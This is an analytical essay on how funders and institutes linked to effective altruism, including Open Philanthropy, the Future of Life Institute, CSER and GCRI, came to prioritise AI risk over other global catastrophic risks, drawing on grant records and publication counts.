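Tallinn's stated priorities are mostly restrictions: certification for data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. He also supports some constructive uses of AI, such as healthcare and tools that assist human thinking. His support for restrictions is some evidence against Cremer and Kemp's suggestion about why the field avoided bans on AI, but it is not decisive, because a committed techno-utopian could also favour a long delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if the future could be enormously valuable, reaching it safely matters far more than reaching it quickly.

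Tallinn and Moskovitz, who have the two largest fortunes in the network, have also begun to fund some of the same grantmaking. In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-process but is due to hold four rounds a year. Its initial money comes from both men and others, and it is expected to give about $20 million this year, according to the digest. When both support a project through the same panel, their support should be counted as one judgement of its merits.

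### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. The institute used the gift for a competition among AI researchers, most of them at universities, and Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. The institute launched a $25 million AI safety programme with his support.

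A gift that large is almost like an endowment, so the Future of Life Institute could have turned to other dangers, and to some extent it did. It spent about $4 million on research into the effects of nuclear war, and its annual award has honoured Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers credited with helping to prevent a nuclear war. It also paid the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI might affect other global risks. But AI remained its main subject. It organised the 2023 open letter on pausing AI training, and in 2024 it offered up to $4 million for projects to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

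This pattern fits a founder effect, since several of the institute's founders were worried about AI from the start. It fits convergence nearly as well, because AI was advancing quickly while the institute was deciding how to spend the money. A funder effect in the ordinary sense is less likely, because the institute had hundreds of millions of dollars and little need to please future donors.

### How the largest donor came to AI

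Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, began as a critic. In 2012 he published a long essay on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on AI risk. (It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the next year.)

Karnofsky thought that the institute's proposed remedy was dangerous. The institute hoped to design a superintelligence whose goals were provably good for humanity, but if the designers made one mistake, they would have built the machine they feared. He also thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool, which only presents them. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. If programmers could build very advanced AI in the same way, much of the danger might disappear.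 He added that the institute's scenario required many assumptions to be true at once, and he saw little in its record to suggest that it was well suited to the work.

AI still wasn't a priority two years later. Open Philanthropy's February 2014 survey, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists seven dangers its researchers had investigated separately: climate change, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and atomically precise manufacturing (a form of nanotechnology). It mentions AI only as a conceivable threat. GiveWell's separate overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, describes AI as a topic "not previously examined".

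The 2014 survey nevertheless shows that the network's ideas reached the donor early. The survey guessed, "with very limited confidence", that new technologies were much more dangerous than natural hazards. It supported the guess with a passage from Bostrom and with Baum's opinion, which he also held with low confidence. Besides the conversations with Baum and Shulman, its listed sources were an article on mass extinctions, a paper by Bostrom and two organisations' tax filings. Shulman did say to expect a bias in published estimates, since people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it.

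At the time, the field's two largest organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had annual budgets of only about $1.1 million each. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, which didn't come out of effective altruism, put climate change ahead of AI. It had given away roughly $10 million in 2011, mostly for climate work.

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI in 2015 and made it a major priority in 2016. In an essay that May, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within 20 years. He argued that the consequences could be enormous and that few other donors were paying attention. That September he explained why he had changed his mind. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying that they hadn't bothered to explain, perhaps including the distinction between tools and agents. As he got to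 know AI researchers, he found that they didn't have a convincing rebuttal. He also mentioned the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and reports from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have simply inherited the founders' priority on AI. Karnofsky knew their arguments in 2012 and rejected the organisation that promoted them, and he later published specific reasons for reconsidering. Because he began as a sceptic, his change of mind counts somewhat in favour of the priority.

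People in the network clearly helped persuade Karnofsky, though. Bostrom wrote the book whose reception impressed him, and Tallinn had co-founded the institute that ran the conference. In the essay explaining his change of mind, Karnofsky also said that he had come to think more highly of the effective altruism community. He might have warmed to the community because its arguments about AI were good, or found the arguments more convincing because he already liked the community more. Probably both happened, and we can't tell from his account which came first.

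He was also responding to evidence, which mainly changed his view of the experts. If AI researchers had had a good answer to Bostrom, someone who talked to many of them would probably have heard it, so not hearing one was some reason to take the danger more seriously. It was weaker evidence than a demonstration of the danger would have been, because researchers who have never studied a problem may have no rebuttal ready, whether or not the problem is real.

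Berger's own change of mind depended more on events. He spent most of his time at Coefficient on global health and American policy, and at first he doubted that work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In his letter he admits that for several years he half expected progress in AI to slow down, but it did not. He cites, among other measurements, an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a software task can be before a model fails at it half the time. By March 2026 he had come to regard continued rapid progress as the default. He notes that financial bubbles also form when people extrapolate recent trends.

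The progress that changed Berger's mind was public, and people who had never heard of effective altruism could see it too. But it is mainly evidence about when very capable AI will arrive, and it doesn't show whether such systems would escape human control or kill everyone if they did. Berger also had colleagues who had worked on AI risk for years and could tell him what the trend might mean. Someone at a climate institute who saw the same progress might have thought first about electricity use.

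### Groups in the network that work on other dangers

Not all of the network's groups put AI first. The Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, is the one most closely associated with AI risk. Its researchers studied AI governance, but also biosecurity, human enhancement, the moral status of digital minds and the apparent absence of alien civilisations.

In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the risk of human extinction from natural causes. If that risk is the same every year, with probability p, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, about as long as *Homo sapiens* is known to have existed, is (1 − p)^200,000. If p were 1 in 14,000, that chance would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If p were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 too. The calculation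 covers every natural hazard, including undiscovered ones, but not nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, which early humans never faced. It gives researchers a reason to worry more about human inventions than about asteroids, whether or not they accept transhumanism or total utilitarianism, but it gives them no reason to worry about one invention more than another.

Open Philanthropy had given the institute over $14 million by late 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp. People also moved between the two. Snyder-Beattie, formerly the institute's director of research, joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and now runs Coefficient's biosecurity programme. The two organisations clearly share origins, but in his case that connection led to work on pandemics rather than AI.

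The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, or ALLFED, is further from the AI stereotype. The engineer David Denkenberger co-founded it in 2017 to study how people could eat after a disaster that blocked the sun. In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and stay there for years, cooling the planet and ruining harvests. ALLFED looks for foods that need little sunlight or tolerate the cold, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A large volcanic eruption or asteroid impact could also darken the sky, so one plan would help with several dangers. This work fits effective altruist reasoning well, because a huge number of lives are at stake and hardly anyone else works on the problem.

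Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a small fund for global catastrophic risks. The charity's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants totaling $1.68 million. Three of them, together worth about $690,000, mainly concern nuclear weapons. The largest of the three, for $400,000, pays researchers at two American institutions to study how a nuclear war might be stopped once it has begun. A second grant, for $250,000, brings together American, Russian and Chinese experts to discuss nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. The third supports informal diplomacy among nuclear experts from rival countries.

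The other seven grants, about $990,000, involve AI in some way. They include informal talks between American and Chinese experts on advanced AI and biosecurity, and a course that teaches arms-control specialists about AI. Even the project on ending nuclear wars covers the possible effects of AI agents. Most of the grants concern rivalry between great powers. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* describes easing competition among the United States, Russia and China as the programme's focus in 2025. If those governments can talk to one another, they have a better chance of handling any of these dangers, so the fund doesn't have to decide which one is largest. The 2025 grants used only a small part of the fund's money. Donors contributed $8.25 million that year, and almost $7.5 million was still unspent in December.

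Founders Pledge also helped start the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Carnegie, PAX sapiens and Longview Philanthropy. Longview advises major donors and directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and awarded 12 projects a total of $5.44 million. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the biggest supporters of nuclear policy research, had stopped its nuclear grants a few years earlier. This gave donors looking for neglected work a good reason to enter the field, whatever they thought about the relative danger of AI.

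These cases are evidence against the idea that groups descended from effective altruism work on AI simply because of their origins. Groups with the same origins and style of argument have also worked on crops, pandemics and nuclear diplomacy. Division of labour explains this variety better than the founders' influence does, especially at ALLFED, whose subject attracts few other researchers. The founders may still influence how these groups choose their subjects. The groups consider how many people a disaster would affect and how little others are doing about it, while a group that started from the needs of poor farmers or from disarmament treaties might use other criteria.

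The amounts are also very unequal. Coefficient spent about 29 times as much on technical AI safety in 2025 as the nuclear consortium awarded in its first call. AI receives far more money than anything else in the network, although counting organisations would make the network look varied.

It is harder to say whether funding for AI has grown at the expense of other dangers. One participant in the discussion of *Historical EA funding data* did a quick analysis and found more money for AI than in the previous five years or so, and about the same for other catastrophic risks. If so, the new AI money was either additional or came from causes such as global health. Another participant objected that this didn't match what was happening to the groups, since ALLFED had had to shrink drastically, CSER and GCRI were smaller, and the Future of Humanity Institute had closed.

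Both could be right, because total funding for dangers other than AI can hold steady while shifting towards biosecurity and away from institutes that study many risks at once. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had financed a large effective altruist fund, also collapsed in November 2022, and Oxford's dispute with the Future of Humanity Institute had separate causes.

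## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge

CSER began with a conversation about AI. In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn said he thought AI was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he knew the idea but had never met anyone who found it so urgent, least of all someone from the software business. He already knew Martin Rees, then master of Trinity College, and thought he could bring Rees and Tallinn together. By the end of 2012 the three had announced plans for a centre.

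Tallinn's concern came from Yudkowsky's essays, so CSER is linked to the rationalist community's founder through one person. Rees came to the subject by another route and had published his own warning in 2003.

### What worried the founders

Tallinn was already campaigning about AI when he met Price. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post from the day after he spoke at a conference in Copenhagen, describes him as having no doubt that people would soon create AI and as fearing that superior machines would wipe out humanity. The university's Centre for Science and Policy then invited him to lecture in Cambridge on evolution, AI and the future of humanity (CSaP, 2012).

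Rees seems to have worried more about biology. Price wrote that Rees's work focused most on biotechnology. When the University of Cambridge announced the project in November 2012, its article quoted Price at length and explained Tallinn's views on AI, but it mentioned Rees only for his position and his books.

Price stood between them. He called AI the case "that got me into this business", though he hadn't seen a strong argument for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. He argued that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, because a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy. Even so, it lets people control their surroundings better than any other species. If engineers build machines without those limits, the machines might control the environment better than we do, whether or not they can write philosophy. A furniture factory with very simple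 goals would be dangerous if it learned that it could make more furniture by seizing resources people need to survive. Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that humanity would come through such a change in good shape. He thought that was enough reason to study the danger, just as a small chance of a crash is enough reason to wear a seat belt.

Cremer and Kemp later objected to this kind of reasoning because it requires sceptics to rule out something nobody can yet observe. But Price used it to argue that AI deserved study, which is a weaker claim than saying AI should come first. He also reported that the scholars he met disagreed about which risks were most pressing. One Cambridge zoologist was most worried about engineered bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched.

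The founders' joint statement of June 2012, quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), lists AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and possible extreme effects of climate change. It doesn't rank them, but AI got most of the publicity. CSER's August post, *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), discusses whether people should treat AI like a suspicious package that might blow up. The university's November article says far more about AI than about any other danger. It opens with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a machine able to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion".

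CSER was founded partly to make the subject respectable. Price told the university's press office that ideas like these can sound like science fiction, and that scholars ignoring them for that reason would be an additional danger. He thought Cambridge was the ideal place to give them prominence and academic standing. Two of CSER's founders already took AI risk seriously and wanted Cambridge's reputation behind the subject, which matters to anyone citing CSER as an independent endorsement of that risk. Price has continued to defend the subject, objecting to newspaper articles that dismissed existential risk from AI, including one in the *Washington Post* that called it purely hypothetical (Price, 2023).

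The founders also used an unusual definition of existential risks. They meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. They left asteroids and volcanoes outside the centre's focus, reasoning that other scientists had studied them fairly well and that they were arguably minor by comparison. CSER's researchers studied volcanoes anyway, so they evidently didn't feel bound by the founders' plans.

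### Help from Oxford, and later directors

When the founders announced CSER, it had no offices or long-term funding. Price approached the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) about applying for grants together, and in January 2013 the two groups asked the European Research Council to fund what would have been CSER's first research programme, a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Its proposed leaders were Price, Rees, FHI's founder Nick Bostrom, and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and what we owe to future generations. Dasgupta later chaired CSER's management board.

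Tallinn provided the seed money, some of which paid FHI for part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's working time so that he could manage the new centre. He had run FHI's programmes on emerging technologies and on modelling catastrophic risks, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He became CSER's founding executive director. The centre's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

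CSER soon influenced the network in return. It helped organise the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that Holden Karnofsky mentioned when explaining why he had changed his mind about AI. Open Philanthropy's turn to AI and CSER's judgement therefore can't serve as independent checks on each other.

Later directors had weaker ties to Oxford. Catherine Rhodes, who works on biosecurity, became executive director in 2019, while Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed as co-director and took charge of an AI programme. He was interim director when CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over that July. Connelly had directed a research programme on planetary threats, including nuclear war. According to *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*, a notice on the EA Forum, Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay on and concentrate more on AI governance and safety.

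Connelly left after about 18 months to oversee AI initiatives at Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor only a one-year post at first. S. M. Amadae is now the director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*.

### The donors

In *Fundraising Success*, CSER thanks ten funders by name for supporting its work from 2019 to 2024. The document gives no amounts and doesn't match funders with projects, so the sums below come from other sources.

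| Origin | Funders CSER names | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist and rationalist network | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for a director; over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022 |
| Outside the network | Templeton World Charity Foundation, Isaac Newton Trust, Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, Blavatnik Family Foundation, Hauser-Raspe Foundation | $1.6 million from Templeton for research on global risks in general; a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust |
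| Unclear | Ahren Innovation Capital, Luke Ding | No amounts published by CSER |

Tallinn, who provided CSER's seed money, has ties to all three of the network's funders. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He has also donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to LittleSis, a database of links between wealthy people and organisations. If all three funders liked CSER's work, that would be stronger evidence of Tallinn's opinion than of a consensus among donors.

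Several of CSER's known grants don't fit the pattern we would expect if donors simply steered it, with network money paying for AI and outside money for other things. For example, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of CSER's early outside funders, paid for a project led by Price, CSER's AI-minded founder, from 2015 to 2018. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which describes the grant, gives AI and biotechnology as its examples of new dangers and warns that AI might take the power to do catastrophic harm "out of our hands altogether".

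The larger example is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER launched in 2016. This ten-year, £10 million project is devoted entirely to AI and is several times the size of any known grant to CSER itself. Its money came from outside effective altruism, though the Leverhulme Trust also supported FHI. Price and his colleagues most likely persuaded an ordinary research funder to share their interest in AI, which would mean that the influence ran mainly from the founders to the donor.

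Rees led *A Science of Global Risk*, a project that the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded with $1,606,435 for December 2019 to November 2022. Its examples of global risks are pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. The grant paid for forecasting, policy design and work with people who manage risks. CSER hired three people for the project in early 2020, none of whom was an AI specialist. One was Lara Mani, whose doctorate was on using video games to explain volcanic risk. The others were a molecular biologist who would work on policy and an engineer who would assist Rees part-time.

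The Future of Life Institute is best known for its work on AI, but its $1 million grant helped CSER hire the historian Connelly. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), which describes the grant, says that CSER couldn't have recruited Connelly without it. It also singles out two of CSER's papers from the previous year for praise, one on climate change and one on volcanoes, which suggests that the institute didn't want CSER to concentrate on AI.

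However, a grant for one purpose can free up money for another. If the Future of Life Institute covers the director's salary, CSER can spend other donations on an AI researcher. Outsiders cannot tell which side paid for more of the centre's work without accounts showing how much each donor gave.

CSER's recruitment in early 2020 is better evidence of its own preferences. It sought up to four researchers, with funding until August 2024. The dates suggest that the money came from the Isaac Newton Trust's five-year grant, though CSER didn't say so. CSER invited applicants from any relevant field when it could have advertised only AI posts, which suggests that it wasn't determined to put AI first.

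### Counting the publications

CSER listed 11 publications in a report to its management board covering November 2018 to April 2019, and another report, from February 2020, summarises 12. The table counts each item once, by the main subject of its title or abstract. Books, reports and journal editorials count the same as papers. Work on existential or global catastrophic risk as a whole has its own row, and "other" covers everything that doesn't mainly concern one of these risks.

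| Main subject | Spring 2019 | February 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Climate change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Existential or catastrophic risk in general | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Other | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| All publications | 11 | 12 | 23 |

AI was the danger CSER wrote about most often, but it was the main subject of only about a fifth of the publications. The largest group dealt with no single danger. It includes a survey of how researchers estimate the probability of existential hazards, and a bibliography that used volunteers and machine learning to sort through 10,001 abstracts. The "other" row contains papers on population ethics, a mathematical model of the Roman Empire, and a study of Japanese households' debts after the 2011 tsunami.

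There are so few publications that one or two doubtful cases make a difference. A report on how companies use personal data to influence people could reasonably count as AI, which would raise the AI total to six. Neither list includes a publication mainly about biology, even though biological risk was one of CSER's four research areas. Its biologists and policy researchers were active, but much of their work consisted of meetings and advice. Lalitha Sundaram, for example, was helping South African groups develop cheap tests for viruses.

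AI was much more prominent in CSER's events in the same period than in its papers. Four of the seven workshops and public events in the spring 2019 report were largely about AI or machine learning, including a workshop with over 20 papers on AI safety. CSER also advised a United Nations panel and a European Union expert group on AI.

CSER also lists work related to Managing Extreme Technological Risk, its Templeton-funded flagship project. The list has 22 items, not counting videos, and none has AI in its title. They include two surveys of emerging threats to wildlife, a paper on preventing volcanic supereruptions and one on the ban on chemical weapons. CSER had a separate research area for AI, so its AI papers may be listed there. Even so, the project's original description gave AI as a leading example of the new dangers, but its output was mostly about other things.

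The Future of Life Institute gives a total of 24 publications for 2022 but does not divide them by risk, so the total does not show whether AI's share had changed by then.

### The AI programme

CSER does its main AI work through AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme it runs jointly with the Leverhulme Centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh took over as the programme's leader in 2019. CSER's list of funders doesn't show who paid for the programme, so it is unclear from the list whether network donors did.

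In 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave argued against dividing concerns about AI into near-term and long-term camps, because the two were connected. CSER's work at the time reflected this view. Shahar Avin ran role-playing exercises in which participants, some from leading AI laboratories, acted out possible futures. Other researchers studied when AI scientists should hold back dangerous results and what people mean by "transformative" AI. CSER was also recruiting a researcher to study different kinds of artificial general intelligence and their risks, a subject closer to the founders' original worry.

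This part of CSER still has close ties to the wider field. Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the Leverhulme Centre, according to Metacast's podcast interview page *Human extinction*, and advises GCRI on its research and management, according to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*. He has also worked for FHI and CSER, so he links three of the institutes in this comparison.

### "Climate Endgame" and the case for other risks

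The best-known example of a different priority is "Climate Endgame", which Luke Kemp of CSER and ten co-authors published in 2022. They argued that scientists had paid far too little attention to the worst possible effects of climate change, including worldwide societal collapse and human extinction. They proposed research on four questions: whether warming could cause mass extinctions, how it might kill or sicken very large numbers of people, how conflict and political or financial instability could spread the harm, and how to combine this evidence in a single assessment.

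Kemp and his co-authors argued that the worst outcomes of climate change were plausible and neglected, which is close to how effective altruists justify working on AI. They did not claim that climate change was more likely than AI to end humanity. The disagreement is over what counts as neglected. A donor who looks at total spending may consider climate change a crowded field, but Kemp's point was that its thousands of researchers rarely studied the most extreme cases. Both could be right, and a centre that accepted both arguments would work on AI and on extreme warming.

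CSER's work on volcanoes has a similar rationale. Mani co-wrote the paper on how badly the world had prepared for huge eruptions, which the Future of Life Institute praised. Food appears less often as a separate subject than as the way other disasters do their damage. One output of Rees's Templeton project is about AI in farming and could count towards either AI or food.

In 2019 CSER reported that Dasgupta would lead a British government review of the economics of biodiversity. A reader in the effective altruism community publicly asked what this had to do with existential risk, pointing out that Polynesian settlers had wiped out a great many species in Hawaii with almost no effect on people anywhere else. A paper that one of CSER's staff had cited gave the centre little support. In it, Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza wrote that biodiversity loss was perhaps not an existential risk, and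 asked what would bring civilisation down if half the world's species disappeared but the number of species in each place stayed about the same.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that CSER had no official position on the question and that his own view was close to Kareiva and Carranza's. He said biodiversity was a small part of CSER's work, which he thought was appropriate. The work was useful, he said, because researchers who help with problems governments already care about learn how policy works and earn officials' trust, which makes officials more willing to listen when those researchers raise more unusual dangers. The reader was unconvinced and thought an economist as influential as Dasgupta might distract politicians from the risks that mattered most.

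The exchange shows that CSER's portfolio is an unreliable guide to its beliefs. At least one of its leaders supported the biodiversity work though he doubted that biodiversity loss was an existential danger, and he hoped the work would help with other risks, including AI. Effective altruists also put some pressure on CSER to narrow its interests, and he publicly defended the wider range.

### CSER since 2023

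In 2023 CSER became part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity at Cambridge. The institute's two other research centres, the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, both study AI.

CSER has also moved into teaching. In 2024 it advertised for two people to lead a master's degree in global risk and resilience, planned to start in October 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* (2024) called it the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. Applications for October 2027 opened in September 2026. According to the university, students learn what drives and multiplies global risks, how governments might reduce them, and what irresponsible research in this area looks like. The description doesn't mention AI or any other particular danger. The university also offers a doctorate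 at CSER, and doctoral students can sit in on parts of the master's course.

Another vacancy, with a start date by September 2026, was equally broad. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* suggests that applicants could come from international security, disaster management, the breakdown of global systems, or future technologies "with transformative potential". AI would fit the last category, but the university had no preference for it. CSaP's staff list, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, includes Kemp, Mani, the AI researcher John Burden, and Charlotte Hammer, an assistant professor of health security.

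The master's degree gives CSER a financial reason to keep its scope broad. When it looked for a new director in 2024, it said that whether the post became permanent would depend on the course's success. A course on many risks can probably attract a wider range of students than one on AI, particularly when the same institute has two AI centres. Tuition income is independent of effective altruist donors, but it can still influence what a centre does.

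### A hybrid from the start

CSER is not independent evidence that institutes outside effective altruism put AI first. Tallinn brought the concern from the rationalist community and paid for the centre's first activities, Price took up the subject because of him, and a manager from FHI built the organisation. If CSER's AI researchers agree with FHI that AI is the greatest danger, their agreement is little further evidence for that view.

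CSER was a hybrid before it had a staff, so it isn't quite a descendant of effective altruism that later diversified, either. Biotechnology and climate change were on the founders' list in June 2012, and Dasgupta joined the first grant application more than two years before CSER had any postdoctoral researchers. Its AI work comes largely from the effective altruist and rationalist network, and much of the rest comes from Rees, Dasgupta and the Cambridge academics who joined them.

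A founder effect explains this mixture fairly well if we count all three founders. It also explains why AI never came to dominate the centre's work, since the founders worried about different risks. It explains the volcano research less well, because the founders had deliberately left that out. The funder effect has weaker support, since donors outside the network paid for AI work and a donor inside it praised work on climate and volcanoes.

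If existential-risk institutes were converging on AI, we would expect CSER to have moved towards it after 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh did, but he had already led the AI programme since 2019, and CSER as a whole spent the years after 2023 building a degree that covers every kind of global risk. This could reflect a division of labour rather than disagreement about the danger of AI, because Cambridge already had two centres nearby working on AI.

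## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

CSER's directors, staff and donors changed too often to show which of them shaped its priorities. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a simpler case. Seth Baum has run it since 2011, and his co-founder Tony Barrett was its director of research until late 2024. Over the same years, its main grants shifted from emerging technologies to AI, and then became much smaller. If GCRI's work shifted to match its grants while the same two people were in charge, the money was probably part of the reason.

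### Risk analysis and early contacts

GCRI is still active in the Society for Risk Analysis, where Baum and Barrett met. Baum trained in climate research, and his doctorate in geography was about discounting, the practice of giving less weight to costs and benefits that are far away in time or space. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists an August 2008 newspaper article called "Reducing catastrophic risk through integrative assessment". GCRI later built its research around that idea, so its central method is older than organised effective altruism.

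Baum also knew the people who were already worried about AI. He reviewed Bostrom and Ćirković's book on global catastrophic risks for the society's journal in 2009. In 2011 he, Ted Goertzel and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an assessment of when experts expected human-level AI. One of the first donations he lists for GCRI was $8,400 in 2011–12 from a donor called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. In 2014 he spoke at two workshops hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and gave a seminar there on nuclear deterrence.

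These contacts make GCRI less of an outsider than its origin suggests. Baum was writing about AI before any donor on his list paid GCRI to do so, but he had already read Bostrom. If both men count AI among the gravest dangers, we can't treat their views as independent.

GCRI also influenced the network. In 2015 Baum and David Denkenberger published papers on refuges and on feeding people after a global food failure, two years before Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED. Baum has been affiliated with CSER since 2017 and now sits on its advisory board.

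### Comparing actions instead of risks

GCRI calls its method integrated assessment, meaning a single study of all the global catastrophic risks and of what people could do about them. It was the institute's flagship project when Baum spoke in Cambridge in 2017, according to CSER's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*. The fullest description is by Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*. They ask what the risks are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them, and by how much. They score each action by its expected cost-effectiveness:

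expected cost-effectiveness = X × (P₀ − P₁) / C

P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe if nobody takes the action, P₁ is the probability if somebody does, C is the action's cost and X is the severity of the catastrophe. In this simple version X is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two actions, and we only need to compare how much each one reduces the probability per dollar.

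A donor with a fixed budget then has a knapsack problem, which means choosing the combination of projects that reduces risk the most without exceeding the budget. In an invented example, a donor has $10 million. An AI project would use all of it and lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points. A food project costs $6 million and lowers it by 0.07 points, and an arms-control project costs $4 million and lowers it by 0.05. If their effects simply add up, the two smaller projects together lower it by 0.12 points, so the donor should choose them, even if AI is the largest danger and even though the AI project lowers the probability more than either of them alone.

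Some actions also reduce several risks at once. Food stockpiles and spare factory capacity would help survivors of a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption, so a donor who pays for them has less need to know which is most likely. Other actions reduce one risk and increase another. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gives the example of nuclear power, which can limit global warming but raise the risk of nuclear war. Superintelligent AI is an extreme case, because it might kill everyone or prevent other catastrophes. Baum and Barrett conclude that whether to turn on such an AI depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. They therefore want to compare whole sets of actions by their effect on the total risk.

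None of this requires deciding which risk is greatest. In *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?*, Baum (2015) discussed the dispute over whether emerging technologies or global warming posed the bigger threat. He wrote that he didn't have an answer yet and that it would be poor form to prejudge the research. He also thought the question might have no correct answer, because people have different skills and opportunities and it may be best for some to work on AI and others on the climate.

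The method still has much in common with effective altruism. Baum planned to compare each action with what others were already doing, which is close to asking how neglected a cause is. Baum and Barrett also give equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live, and mention that space colonisation could make the future enormously valuable. Much of this resembles the outlook that Cremer and Kemp criticise.

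But Baum and Barrett disagree with Bostrom about smaller disasters. Bostrom dismissed the 1918 influenza and the two world wars because they hardly show on a graph of world population. Baum and Barrett reply that we should compare the actual world with one in which those disasters never happened, since even a small loss becomes very large if it lasts forever. They also think the survivors of a disaster that killed 99% of humanity might not rebuild. On their view, nuclear war and climate change matter more than they would to someone who counts only extinction, and AI's ability to kill everyone does less to set it apart from other risks.

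They acknowledge that the formula has a weakness, since a single value of X treats all global catastrophes as equally bad. If an AI takeover would leave no survivors and a nuclear war would leave billions, the takeover deserves extra weight, which could change the comparison between projects. The project was also far too big for the institute. The 2018 paper offers a concept and some initial work, and at the end of 2024 Baum was still saying that an institute like his was needed to assess the size of the various risks.

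### Publications and money

The table compares GCRI's output with its sources of funding. The output figures up to 2020 count the articles, chapters, conference papers and reports on Baum's CV. Those for 2021 to 2024 come from GCRI's annual reports, which cover the whole institute and include some blog posts and magazine articles. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from Baum's CV and website. Each item is counted once, by its main subject, and a dash marks a figure these sources don't give.

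| Years | AI | Nuclear war | Another danger | Several dangers | Other | Largest listed funders | Core team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–14 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | US Department of Homeland Security ($85,000) | — |
| 2015–16 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Homeland Security and the Future of Life Institute ($100,000 each) | — |
| 2017–18 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Gordon Irlam ($325,000) | — |
| 2019–20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Irlam ($250,000), Survival and Flourishing Fund ($140,000) | — |
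| 2021 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Survival and Flourishing Fund ($257,000), Irlam ($200,000) | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Irlam ($200,000) | 4 |
| 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none listed | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Survival and Flourishing Fund ($53,000) | 2, then 1 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | — | 1 at the start |
| 2026, to August | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | — | — |

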